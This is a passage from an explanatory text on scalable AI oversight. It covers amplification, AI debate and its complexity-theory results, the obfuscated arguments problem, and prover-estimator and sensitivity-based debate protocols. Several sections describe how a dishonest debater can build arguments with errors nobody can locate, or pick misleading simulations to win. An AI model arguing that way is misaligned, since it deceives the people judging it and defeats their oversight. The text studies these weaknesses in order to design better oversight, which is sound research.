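The philosopher and logician Jaakko Hintikka studied questioning without such a table. Hamami's *An Inquisitive Formalization of Interrogative Inquiry* describes Hintikka's model, a game between an Inquirer and Nature. The Inquirer starts with background knowledge and tries to establish a conclusion. On each turn, she either draws a logical inference or puts a question to Nature and adds the answer to her premises. She may ask a question only after establishing what it presupposes. For example, she must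 establish that somebody took a horse before asking who took it.

Hintikka argued that choosing the best question amounts to choosing the best step in a proof. Suppose the Inquirer knows that somebody took the horse but can't ask who. Logicians normally give the unknown person a temporary name, such as "a", and reason about a. Asking "Who took the horse?" starts from the same premise and does a similar job, except that Nature supplies a real name.

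In a longer inquiry, the Inquirer has many premises of this kind, and her progress depends heavily on which she takes up first. Hintikka and his colleagues concluded that, if Nature can answer, the best premise to take up next is the same whether she reasons about it or asks about it.

If they are right, we shouldn't expect a general recipe for good questions, because there is none for finding proofs. No computable formula can even give a limit on the length of a statement's shortest proof based on the length of the statement. With such a formula, a machine could decide whether any given statement has a proof by trying every proof up to the limit, and Alonzo Church and Turing showed that no machine can decide this for every statement.

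But the argument is less exact than the results on decision trees, because it matches one choice with another without measuring how hard either is. A real name can also be more useful than a temporary one. If the Inquirer learns that the groom took the horse, she may next want to ask about his debts, which she had no reason to consider while she knew the thief only as "a".

Hintikka and his colleagues also proved that yes/no questions are enough to establish anything the Inquirer can establish by questioning. The proof replaces each question with a yes/no question about its answer. If Nature replied "the groom" when asked who took the horse, then "Did the groom take the horse?" gets a yes and supplies the same premise. They stressed that this replacement is possible only with hindsight. The Inquirer has to think of the groom before she can ask the yes/no question, but she can ask who took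 the horse without having thought of him.

The Inquirer also doesn't have to establish anything before asking a yes/no question, because its presupposition, that the statement is either true or false, always holds. She may therefore ask about any statement, including one that nothing in her premises suggests. Such a question works like a lemma, an intermediate result that a mathematician proves on the way to a theorem. Logicians can rewrite any proof in standard logic without lemmas, but the rewritten proof can be enormously longer. Much of the skill in finding short proofs lies in thinking of the right lemma.

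### The training questions in amplification

In amplification, H chooses the subquestions, and the system's designer chooses the questions that X trains on. As the permutation task showed, the training questions have to include every subquestion that will come up. Christiano and colleagues add that the proportion of each kind of question matters too, because it determines how X divides its limited capacity among them.

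In that task, the power k in σᵏ ranged from 2 to 63. The researchers picked the number of binary digits in k, from two to six, and then the digits, so a fifth of the questions were about σ² and σ³, which X has to learn first. If they had given every k the same chance, only about 3 per cent of the questions would have been about those two powers, and more than half would have had a k of 32 or more.

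They could arrange this because they had written the program that split the questions, so they knew which subquestions would arise. For realistic tasks, they suggest starting from questions that matter in their own right, and they leave the designer to build a suitable training mix from there.

The designer could record the subquestions that H asks, add them to the mix, and then do the same for their subquestions, but would have to keep revising the mix as X improved. H's second subquestion depends on X's answer to the first, and X initially answers at random. The early records will therefore contain many follow-up questions to nonsense answers, and may lack the questions that a well-trained X's answers would prompt.

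H may also have to choose subquestions without seeing all of the material. Christiano and colleagues give the example of asking what the largest risks are in implementing a hundred-page design document. They hope that H can look at small parts of the document and split the question into pieces that depend on less and less of it, until each depends on an isolated fact. This could easily miss a risk that comes from a conflict between pages 12 and 80 if neither page looks worrying by itself. H could have X compare every pair of pages, but there are 4,950 pairs, and some conflicts involve three pages.

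### Training a model to ask

Irving and colleagues describe amplification using three trained models. A Questioner produces subquestions, an Answerer answers them, and a Checker combines the answers. The Questioner learns by imitating people, so its training doesn't push it to ask better questions than they do. Irving and colleagues point out that it may take superhuman ability to find subquestions that would expose a wrong answer, particularly when many might be relevant.

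They use the question of where to go on vacation to show how the number of options matters. Suppose there are 1,000 destinations, and a person can say which of any two is better. If amplification compares them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, it needs ten rounds and 999 comparisons. In a debate, one debater names a destination and the other tries to name a better one, so the person makes only one comparison. The debaters do the searching, and the person doesn't have to think of any subquestions.

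Irving and colleagues suggest giving amplification the same advantage by training the Questioner as an adversary of the Answerer. The Questioner would try to help the Checker find inconsistencies in the Answerer's answers, and it could learn to ask questions that no person would think of.

Suppose the Answerer claims that a transit line will cost $6 million a year to maintain. A person might ask whether this includes repairs and get a plausible yes. An adversarial Questioner might instead ask for the cost at each of the line's three depots. If the answers are $3 million, $3 million and $2 million, the Checker only has to add them up to see that they don't match the claimed total.

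Their paper does not test the proposal; its only experiment was a debate about images. The proposal also has two limitations. First, the Questioner gains only from faults that the Checker can recognise, so it has no incentive to ask a question whose significance the Checker would miss. Second, a question that exposes a wrong answer may not help anyone find the right one. The depot figures show that the Answerer has contradicted itself, but the true cost could be $6 million, $8 million or something else.

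### Asking which question to ask

Christiano and colleagues mention that once X is very sophisticated, H might delegate even the task of identifying a useful subquestion. If "Which question should I ask?" has a well-defined right answer, choosing the questions is no special problem, because this is just another question for the oracle.

For the lockers, it does. The best first test is one that begins a plan with the lowest possible average, and whether a plan with a given average exists is a question in NP. Suppose there are 1,024 available tests, and the saleswoman has an oracle for NP-complete problems. She can find the lowest average in at most 19 questions by repeatedly halving the range of possible averages. She can then identify the best first test with ten more questions, one for each binary digit of its number. Once she has the result of that test, she can choose the next one the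 same way. The procedure determines all the planning questions, so she doesn't need the oracle to choose them.

For the transit system, the right answer is less clear. A useful subquestion might be one whose answer improves H's final judgement, but measuring the improvement requires scoring final judgements, which nobody can do for this task. Christiano and colleagues write that if there were an external measure of quality, people wouldn't need to propose a decomposition, because an AI could search for whatever worked best.

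We could instead define the right subquestion as the one H would choose after thinking about it for a very long time. This is Christiano's imagined deliberation again, and nobody could run it to check X's prediction.

H could also ask X which question would help decide which subquestion to ask, and so on, but at some level H must decide without help whether to follow a suggestion. That decision may be easier than thinking of the subquestion, just as recognising a good move can be easier than finding one. H could compare two suggested subquestions, as the shortest-path program compared two first stops, but would need some sense of which one leads closer to an answer.

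### Does all useful reasoning split into small parts?

In one sense, any thinking that a computer could carry out can be broken into small questions, because the halving method used for HCH splits any computation with limited memory into single steps. Suppose an experienced engineer studies a bridge design for five minutes and says that it will fail. If a computer could in principle reproduce the engineer's thinking, a tree of small questions could too. But H would have to know the rule for a single step of that thinking and write out its complete state in each question, which nobody can do.

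The practical question is whether people who lack the engineer's experience can, with a manageable amount of work, find subquestions that make up for that lack. The 2018 amplification experiments and the million-step puzzle provide little evidence on this, because both relied on ready-made decompositions.

Christiano and colleagues argue that H has to meet only a low standard. Anyone who can solve a task alone can also do H's part by ignoring X, so splitting a task with X's help is never harder than solving it alone. The modest gains they count on can also compound. If each round of training made X 10 per cent better by some measure, 25 rounds would make it more than ten times better.

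This argument assumes that the gains continue. If H runs out of subquestions that help, the combined system does no better than X alone, and X has nothing more to learn from it. X could stop improving well short of the engineer's ability, even if every earlier round had gone well. A person who can split easy questions may not know how to split hard ones, and success on the easy ones wouldn't reveal this in advance.

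A well-known puzzle illustrates the difficulty. If two diagonally opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, 31 dominoes that each cover two adjacent squares cannot cover the remaining 62 squares. The answers to two subquestions explain why. The first is how many squares of each colour remain (32 of one and 30 of the other), and the second is how many of each colour a domino covers (one). Thirty-one dominoes would therefore cover 31 squares of each colour. Both subquestions are easy to answer, but many adults would never think to ask about colour.

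Someone optimistic about decomposition could reply that thinking of colour can also be broken into smaller questions. H might ask what every domino has in common wherever it lies, a sensible question for many puzzles, and colour is a natural answer. But H might just as sensibly ask where the first domino could go, then the second, and end up with a vast number of cases to work through.

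## Judging answers through debate

Someone who would never think to ask about the colours on a chessboard could still follow an argument that relied on them. Debate makes use of this by having the two AI systems look for weak points in each other's case, so that the person only has to decide who won.

### The rules of the game

Irving and colleagues describe the simplest version in four steps.

1. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, see a question.
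2. Each states an answer. The answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
4. The judge reads the debate and picks the winner.

Each debater tries only to win, and one side's win is the other's loss. The judge follows instructions in ordinary language, for example to choose the debater who said the most useful true thing.

On the vacation question, suppose Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate goes on until one debater sees no way to change the judge's mind and resigns. It shouldn't stop as soon as the judge feels sure, because the judge may have felt sure of Bali before hearing about the passport and sure of Alaska right after.

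The debaters follow a single line of argument rather than listing everything that matters, such as the beaches and the weather. A debater who abandons that line loses. If Alice had responded to Bali by switching to Hawaii, Bob would have won, because Bali had already beaten her first answer. A single line can represent all the others only if both debaters choose their best reply at every turn. Similarly, a novice can get a fair idea of which of two Go professionals is stronger by watching one game and counting the score, without understanding the moves.

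Irving and colleagues' argument depends on the claim that, in this game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. They say that only experiments can show whether this holds in a given setting, and they report one that used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier that was given only a few pixels of each picture. When the pixels were chosen at random, it classified 59.4 per cent of digits correctly from six pixels and 48.2 per cent from four.

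In the debate, an honest debater named the true digit and a liar named a false one. They then took turns revealing pixels, which they couldn't fake, and the judge chose the likelier of the two digits. The honest debater won 88.9 per cent of the time with six pixels and 85.2 per cent with four, although the liar could use whichever false digit worked best. When the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance and won whenever the judge guessed wrong, the honest debater's win rate fell to 74.4 per cent with six pixels and 59.7 per cent with four. A search program chose each move by trying out continuations on the judge, so the results are closer to ideal play than to what trained debaters would achieve.

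### Adding statements

Irving and colleagues study what debate could do in principle by replacing the human judge with a polynomial-time procedure H. Alice argues that the answer to a question q is yes, Bob argues that it is no, and H outputs 1 if Alice wins and 0 if Bob does.

If nobody makes a statement, H has to answer q alone and can solve only problems in P. If Alice makes one statement, she can give H a short proof to check, such as an itinerary within the budget, so H can solve problems in NP.

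If Bob can reply, the judge can answer harder questions. Suppose any of 30 trains may run late, and the saleswoman asks whether some itinerary will get her home by Friday whichever trains are late. There are about a billion combinations of delays, and the worst one isn't obvious, because a late train can ruin one connection and rescue another. Alice names an itinerary, Bob names a combination of delays, and the judge works through the timetable once. If the saleswoman will hear about the delays at her first stop and can then change the rest of her trip, Alice needs a third statement to give the new plan.

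We can write these debates as formulas, where ∃x means "there is an x such that" and ∀y means "for every y".

| Number of statements | The answer is yes if | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) = 1 | P |
| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) = 1 | NP |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1 | Σ₂P |
| n, a fixed number | ∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … H(q, x₁, …, xₙ) = 1 | ΣₙP |
| Polynomial in the length of q | The same, with more quantifiers for longer questions | PSPACE |

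Alice chooses the values marked ∃, and Bob chooses those marked ∀. The classes of problems for each fixed number of statements together make up the polynomial hierarchy. Most theorists expect each extra statement to add new problems to the class, but nobody has proved this.

Irving and colleagues match the first rows to ways of training AI. With no statements, the judge supplies the answers and a model learns to copy them, as in supervised learning. With one statement, a model looks for answers the judge will approve, as in reinforcement learning. Debate extends the series to cases where the judge must hear the objections to an answer before assessing it.

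### Why debate reaches PSPACE

The theorem behind the last row is that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play gives the right answer after polynomially many statements. Irving and colleagues prove it by citing a textbook result that every such problem can be written as a formula of the kind in that row.

The mathematics is much older than AI debate. In *Alternation* (1981), Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer studied machines that branch in two ways. At some points a machine outputs yes if at least one branch leads to yes, and at others only if every branch does. They proved that such machines, running in polynomial time, solve exactly the problems in PSPACE. In *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (1998), Feigenbaum restates the theorem as a contest between two players with unlimited computing power, who argue before a polynomial-time referee.

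The proof by Chandra and colleagues uses the same halving as the HCH argument. It considers a machine with polynomial memory whose complete state fits in m bits, so, as before, the machine stops within 2ᵐ steps. We can have it clear its memory before stopping and then stay in the resulting state, so every run that answers yes ends in the same final state. Alice claims that 2ᵐ steps take the machine from its starting state to that final state.

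1. Alice writes down the state that the machine is supposedly in halfway through.
2. Bob picks the first half or the second half.
3. They do the same with the half he picked, and so on for m rounds, until a single step is left. The judge checks it against the machine's rules.

If Alice's claim is true, she can write the true halfway state every time, so both halves are true and Bob never reaches a false step. If her claim is false, at least one half is false whatever state she writes, because two true halves would make the whole claim true. Bob picks a false half each time, and the last step fails the judge's check. So Alice can win exactly when the answer is yes.

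In each round, Alice gives m bits and Bob gives one, so a debate of m rounds is m² + m bits long. With m = 100, the judge reads only 10,100 bits, because the debate follows a single path down the tree. The people in HCH would have to work through the whole tree.

Debates with polynomially many statements can't settle questions outside PSPACE, because a machine can try every line of argument in turn, reusing the same memory, as it can for Go.

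### Counting the primes below 16

Irving and colleagues illustrate the method with the question of how many primes there are from 0 to 15. The true answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice claims seven. She has to give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to her total. Bob then picks the count he says is wrong.

| Range | Alice's count | True count | Alice's counts for the halves | Bob picks |
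|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 6 | 4 and 3 | 8 to 15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 2 | 1 and 2 | 12 to 15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 14 to 15 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 1 | 15 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge finds that 15 is 3 × 5, so she loses. She could have put the extra prime somewhere else, for example by claiming five primes from 0 to 7 and two from 8 to 15, but Bob would then have challenged her count for 0 to 7. If she had claimed six primes in total, she could have given the true count every time, and Bob would have had no false count to challenge.

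The judge only has to check four sums and test one number, because Bob knows which half is false. If Bob guessed, and Alice kept one half correct each time, he would have a 1 in 16 chance of following the error to the end. For numbers of up to 100 bits, the debate takes 100 rounds, and his chance by guessing would be about 1 in 10³⁰.

To pick the right half without guessing, Bob has to know how many primes it contains. The best method that Irving and colleagues cite for counting primes of up to n bits takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps, or about 10¹⁵ when n is 100. If Bob has limited computing power, he might be unable to count them, even if he is sure that Alice's total is wrong.

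### Reading only part of the debate

The judge in these debates reads every statement. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how much of a debate a judge needs to read. They define the debate query complexity of a yes/no function as the smallest number of bits the judge can read and still always reach the right verdict. This count includes any bits of the input that the judge reads, but the debate can be any length.

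The main tool is cross-examination, in which one debater, Alice, writes out a whole computation and the other, Bob, points to a single step. The computation is a circuit, a network of gates that each compute one bit from two others. Alice writes down the value of every gate. Bob points to a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs, or to the final gate if its value contradicts Alice's answer. The judge checks only that gate. If every gate were right, the final value would be right too, so a false final value means there is an error for Bob to point to.

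We can try this on the earlier formula with solutions 010 and 101,

(x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₃) and (not x₂ or not x₃).

Suppose Alice claims that 001 is also a solution. The circuit has three "or" gates and two "and" gates, counting each "not" as part of the gate it feeds. Alice writes 1 for all five. Bob points to the first "or" gate. The judge reads Alice's value, 1, and the two inputs, 0 and 0, and sees that the value should be 0.

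Bob needs three bits to identify one gate out of five, and the judge needs three more to check it, so the judge reads six bits in all. Reading the three bits of 001 and evaluating the formula would have been quicker, but cross-examination saves the judge a lot of reading when the circuit is large. For a circuit with s gates, the judge reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits, rounded up. With a million gates, Alice has to write a million bits, while the judge reads at most 23, using 20 to find the gate and three to check it.

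Irving and colleagues had described an informal version in 2018. Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, disagree about a proof thousands of pages long, and Alice says that Lemma 23.8 on page 1729 contains the first mistake. By saying "first", she accepts everything before it. If Bob shows that the lemma follows from earlier results, she can't defend her claim by rejecting those results one after another.

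### How little the judge can read

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that if the right answer can depend on any of n input bits, the judge must read at least about log₂ n bits. Suppose the judge reads ℓ bits and chooses each based on those already read. The first bit is in a fixed position, the second is in one of at most two, the third is in one of at most four, and so on. Across all possible debates, the judge can therefore look at no more than 2^ℓ − 1 positions. Each of the n input bits must be among these positions, since otherwise changing it could never change the verdict, so n is at most 2^ℓ − 1.

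In a debate over whether a string of a million bits has an odd number of 1s, the judge needs to read at least 20 bits, because changing any bit changes the answer. Reading 23 bits is enough, because a circuit can solve the problem with 999,999 gates that each output 1 only when their two inputs differ.

The two limits are close here, and proving that a problem needs many more bits would be difficult. If somebody showed that a problem in NP needs at least log₂ n + 6 bits, the cross-examination bound would imply that its circuits have at least 8n gates. The best lower bound that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite for a specific problem of this kind is about 5n, and theorists have been trying to improve such bounds for decades.

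The main theorem shows that a judge can settle a problem by reading O(log n) bits, meaning at most a constant times log n, exactly when the problem is in PSPACE/poly. This is the class of decision problems that a machine can solve with polynomial memory and an advice string. The advice can depend only on the input's length, and its own length can grow only polynomially.

The proof that every problem in PSPACE/poly is on the list combines the two kinds of debate. Alice and Bob first hold an ordinary debate before a polynomial-time judge. Alice then writes out the whole calculation that this judge would use to reach a verdict, and Bob points to one gate in it. If the calculation has nᶜ gates, the real judge reads at most c·log₂ n + 3 bits.

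In the other direction, a judge who reads at most a·log₂ n bits can look in only about nᵃ places. A polynomial-size table can list where the judge looks next after each possible reading and what the final verdict is. The debaters can skip any round the judge never reads, so the debate needs only polynomially many rounds. With the table as its advice, a machine with polynomial memory can work out who wins.

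Advice is involved because the definition allows a separate judge for each input length, even if no single program produces them all. One bit of advice can make it possible to solve a problem that no machine could solve without it. For example, suppose the answer for every input of length n depends only on whether the nth computer program ever stops. No machine can work this out for every n, but the advice for length n can give the answer.

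Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a million-bit input needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. That figure leaves out the constant factor c. If the judge's calculation takes n² gates, their bound is 43 bits, and if it takes n³, it is 63. Both numbers are still tiny, but they measure how many bits the judge reads, not how much of a person's time this takes. To use those bits, the judge has to know what a particular gate in the circuit is supposed to do, and most questions that people care about don't come with a circuit.

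### Changing the game

A judge who tosses coins can read even less of the debate. Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) proved in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* that for every problem in PSPACE, such a judge needs to read only a constant number of bits of the debate, however long it runs. The debaters write their statements in a code that spreads each piece of information over many bits. A false statement disagrees with the rest of the debate in many places, so a few randomly chosen bits are likely to reveal it. The judge is always right when the answer is yes, and is wrong with at most a small fixed probability when it is no.

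This is consistent with the lower bound of about log₂ n, because Condon and colleagues count only the bits the judge reads from the debate, not those read from the question. When both are counted, tossing coins hardly helps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that a judge who tosses coins and may be wrong a third of the time still has to read at least log₂ n − 3 bits.

In theory, the judge may not need Bob. Feigenbaum describes games in which coin tosses replace one player's moves. The remaining player can convince the judge with probability at least 2/3 if the answer is yes, and at most 1/3 if it is no. These games also solve exactly the problems in PSPACE. But the proofs turn the question into algebra so that random challenges will expose a lie, and nobody knows how to do that for a choice between Alaska and Bali. For questions like these, an opponent who looks for the flaw is much more useful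 than random challenges.

A different change to the rules may let debate settle questions beyond PSPACE. In the halving debate, Alice has to write down the machine's complete state. If the state is too long to write down, she can describe it vaguely, wait for Bob to pick a half, and then fill in whatever details make that half look right. Some researchers have proposed letting Bob question a copy of Alice from an earlier point in the debate, which they also call cross-examination. The copy doesn't know which half Bob will pick. If it gives a different value for some bit of the state than Alice does later, Bob can show the judge the contradiction.

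The researchers who proposed this rule say it extends debate to NEXP, the class of problems in which a yes answer has a proof that may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. They also suspect the new game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that neither side would want to change. That could make it hard to train debaters to play it.

### What the proofs assume

The theorems assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally. Irving and colleagues hope to approximate optimal play by training a model to debate a copy of itself, as programs have learned to play Go, but they know of no theoretical reason to expect this training to converge on it. Both debaters might learn to be honest and then, with no lies to catch, lose the ability to catch them. One could then go back to lying and win for a while. Training against earlier versions of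 the debaters sometimes prevents such cycles.

The judge also has to be right about the last step. If the judge in the prime debate believed that 15 was prime, Alice would win even though Bob had made the right choice every time. A human judge might make this kind of mistake, though a polynomial-time procedure never would.

Debate also relies on an assumption about how the parts of an argument combine. When Alice's total is wrong, Bob can always find a wrong half, because the total is the sum of the halves. Irving and colleagues say that debate works perfectly when considerations combine by a simple operation like addition, but that it isn't clear whether it does in general. Suppose Alice argues for one of the two transit designs from ten modest pieces of evidence. Bob could show that one piece proves very little, and a judge used to debates about primes might reject her whole case. Irving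 and colleagues suggest making debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if it was overstated.

Polynomially many statements can also be far too many for a person to read. Irving and colleagues therefore want the judge to reward a debater who admits that a question is too hard and can defend that admission. If no defense were required, a debater could claim that every question is too hard. For example, if the question is who wins a certain board game, Alice might say that nobody can settle it in 100 moves. The debaters then play the game, with Bob trying to win within 100 moves and Alice trying to hold him off. If Bob succeeds, he has proved her wrong.

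Because Irving and colleagues treat the complexity results only as analogies, they draw from them only the hope that debate will be limited by the models' capacity and people's ability to train them, rather than by the judge's feedback. This is much weaker than concluding that debate solves every problem in PSPACE, and it leaves open whether a human judge is good enough for the analogy to apply.

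### Simulations with chance events

The halving debate can also settle what a simulation predicts after an enormous number of steps, if each state determines the next. If chance plays a part, Alice can cheat in a way the judge won't notice by checking single steps.

Suppose the question is whether a new transit line will pay for itself over 30 years, and that each year has an even chance of being good or bad for business. Alice presents a simulation in which all 30 years are good. Bob can challenge any year, but a good year is plausible, so every step passes, even though the whole sequence has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of happening.

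In this example, Bob could ask the judge to look at the number of good years, which should be near 15. Irving and colleagues agree that an honest debater can sometimes use such a measure to expose a misleading simulation, but they doubt that a suitable one always exists.

The theorem still holds, because we can make the random choices before the debate and include them in the question. Each state then determines the next, and Alice can't choose random outcomes that favor her. But the debaters would have to work out exactly what follows from one particular set of random choices. Irving and colleagues think real systems probably couldn't learn to do this, especially in a chaotic setting, where a tiny early difference can lead to very different results.

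Bob could instead present a second simulation, just as plausible step by step, in which the line loses money. This would suggest that a single simulation can't settle the question. But a dishonest Bob could do the same by choosing 30 bad years, even if Alice's simulation was typical. Irving and colleagues leave open the problem of finding a natural form of debate for such simulations.

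## What judging costs when the debaters have limited computing power

In the debate about primes, Bob won because he could tell which of Alice's two counts was false. The PSPACE theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always do this. A real debater may know that Alice's conclusion is wrong without knowing which part of her argument is wrong.

### Obfuscated arguments

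In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that nobody can feasibly locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

The original example is the question of whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number whose two large prime factors nobody is known to have found. An honest debater can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime, and can prove that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks some number X and argues as follows.

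1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor less than X.
2. It has no prime factor greater than X.
3. It therefore has no prime factors.

The honest debater knows that at least one of the first two claims is false, but can't say which. If he could always tell which range contained a factor, he could keep halving the range and find the smaller prime in about 1,024 rounds. So to win the debate he would have to factor RSA-2048.

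The dishonest debater can likewise claim that the proof about the test must contain a mistake somewhere. The judge then has two long arguments, and neither debater can point to an error in the other's. Any step she checks will be right if it comes from the honest argument, and almost certainly right if it comes from the dishonest one.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real debate. The honest debater could argue that a mistake in the proof about the test would be much easier to find than a factor, so failing to find a mistake is better evidence than failing to find a factor. They had more trouble with the physics questions in their experiments. For every question they had been studying, they could construct dishonest arguments that they couldn't distinguish from honest ones.

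To construct a misleading argument, the dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if his answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if his answer is wrong. He argues that the subclaim holds and supports his answer, then defends it with further subclaims of the same kind. He doesn't need to know which subclaims are false. Honest arguments were also long and fragile. In two examples, the honest debater had reached around 30 steps with less than half of the argument written out, and the judge often needed to be at least 99 per cent sure of a step to side with him.

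Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust an argument only when a random search would probably find a flaw in it if it were wrong. This may be because the argument is short, or because it would take many flaws to overturn it. In terms of complexity classes, they say polynomial-time debaters can establish only conclusions in MA, not everything in PSPACE. MA is the version of NP in which the checker may make random choices and has a small chance of error.

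### Writing out the whole argument

One way to avoid the problem is to make Alice write out every step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) models human judgement as an oracle that the debaters and the judge can all consult. An AI system predicts what a person would say when a debater consults the oracle, but a person answers when the judge does, so only the judge's questions take up human time.

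Suppose the correctness of an answer can be worked out in T steps, some of which are human judgements. Alice writes down all T steps, Bob points to one, and the judge checks it, as in cross-examination. Bob can find any error by working through the steps himself. The honest debater wins with work roughly proportional to T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The debate requires a constant number of human judgements, however large T is.

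A second version allows for human judgements that vary from person to person. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out one study, predicting that three-quarters of human raters would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob disputes this prediction, the judge asks a sample of raters, and Alice wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

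Small errors in such predictions could add up over many steps, so the theorem assumes that if every judgement's probability changes by at most δ, the probability of the final answer changes by at most Kδ. The number of human judgements grows with K² but not with T. With the constants in the published protocol, it is more than eight million even when K is 1, although proofs like this rarely aim for the smallest possible constants.

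The debaters' work is a bigger obstacle. If each question splits into q subquestions and the splitting continues for d levels, the full argument has qᵈ leaves. With 99 subquestions and three levels, that is 970,299. Doubly-efficient debate can settle the top question with a single human judgement, but Alice and Bob still need time of order qᵈ to write out and check the tree. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument people can judge may be too long to produce even when an AI system's own route to the answer is short. In that case the debaters can explore only part of the tree, and obfuscation becomes possible again.

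### Asking Bob for probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) returns to exploring one path and changes what Bob has to do. The protocol first appeared in 2025, and the 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for the possible combinations of answers. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks Bob got wrong, says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim in turn.

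Alice earns points when Bob's new estimates differ from his previous one in the direction she named, and Bob loses the same number of points. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the new estimates.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and give each a 90 per cent chance of being true. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only a tenth. Alice therefore gains little, and Bob never has to find the false subclaim.

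Bob can use the same tactic against an honest argument. If all ten subclaims are true and the conclusion needs all of them, he can still say that exactly one is false. He is then completely wrong about the conclusion but off by only a tenth on each subclaim. The theorem therefore requires Alice to have a stable decomposition, meaning that if each subanswer is wrong with probability at most ε, the combined answer is wrong with probability at most ρε, for some fairly small number ρ. In the example, ρ is ten. An honest Alice with only unstable arguments will lose, but the protocol still protects the judge from false claims. The theorem also requires Alice to be able to answer every subclaim herself.

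The guarantee covers the average over many questions, so the verdict on a particular question may be wrong. It also assumes that Alice settles on a strategy first and Bob then adapts to it (a Stackelberg game). For training, the paper recommends updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. The proof builds Bob's strategy using a procedure that needs the right answers at every step, so it shows that a good enough Bob exists but not how to compute his strategy.

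Bob's strategy can also be very large, because he has to handle every combination of answers to the q subclaims. The bound on its size grows in proportion to q · 2³ᑫ. The factor 2³ᑫ is about a billion for ten subclaims and about 2.5 × 10⁸⁹ for 99, so the guarantee is useful only when each claim splits into a few parts. The protocol also drops counterarguments, and UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists restoring them as an open problem.

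### Measuring how fragile an argument is

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) keeps the requirement of stability but gives Bob a much simpler job. Suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 published papers on a topic are sound and support some conclusion, and she says that 66 do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 claims about individual papers are false. Bob doesn't need to know which papers are bad, because if he picks one of the 66 claims at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance (about 26 per cent) of picking a false one.

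If Alice says that only 50 papers support the conclusion, one false paper is enough to overturn her claim, but Bob may have only a 1 in 50 chance of picking it. The protocol therefore lets him reject an argument that depends too heavily on a few subclaims.

The measure he uses is fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. Let f be the aggregator, which turns q yes/no subanswers into an answer, and suppose Alice has given an answer to each subclaim. A sensitive block is a set of subclaims such that reversing all of Alice's answers in the set reverses the output of f. Give each sensitive block B a weight w(B). Then

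ρ = the maximum of Σ w(B) over all sensitive blocks B,

where no weight is negative and, for every subclaim, the weights of the blocks that contain it add up to at most 1. So ρ is large when there are many ways to overturn the answer that have few subclaims in common.

This is a linear program, a problem of maximising or minimising a sum under constraints that are also sums. Every such program with an optimum has a partner, called its dual, with the same optimum. The dual here gives each subclaim i a weight t(i):

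ρ = the minimum of Σ t(i) over all subclaims i,

where no weight is negative and the weights of the subclaims in every sensitive block add up to at least 1.

The first total never exceeds the second. Since each block's t-weights add up to at least 1, Σ w(B) is at most the sum of w(B) · t(i) over all pairs in which B contains i. If we group that sum by subclaim, each t(i) is multiplied by the total w-weight of the blocks containing i, which is at most 1, so the sum is at most Σ t(i). If we find weights of both kinds with the same total, that total must be ρ.

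For Alice's claim about 66 papers, we can give each of the 66 a weight of 1/17 and the other 33 a weight of 0. Every sensitive block contains at least 17 of the 66, so its weights add up to at least 1. The total weight is 66/17. In the other program, we can spread equal weight over all sets of 17 papers from the 66, so that the sets containing any given paper have a total weight of 1. Adding these totals over the 66 papers gives 66, but this counts each set 17 times, so the total weight of the sets is also 66/17. Since the two programs give the same total, ρ is 66/17, or about 4.

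| Alice's claim | False subclaims needed to overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| All 99 papers support the conclusion, and a majority is enough | 50 | 1.98 |
| 66 do, and a majority is enough | 17 | 3.88 |
| 55 do, and a majority is enough | 6 | 9.17 |
| 50 do, and a majority is enough | 1 | 50 |
| All 99 do, and all of them must | 1 | 99 |

When a conclusion needs all q subclaims to hold and Alice says they all do, ρ equals q. The stability that prover-estimator debate requires is the same condition, because an argument is stable with constant ρ exactly when its fractional block sensitivity at the right answers is at most ρ.

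### Bob's sampling rule and the proof

Before the debate, everyone agrees on an aggregator, the number of levels d and an upper limit on ρ. Alice states her answer, and each level then has three steps.

1. Alice splits the current question into q subquestions and answers them all. If the aggregator doesn't turn her subanswers into the answer she has already given, she loses.
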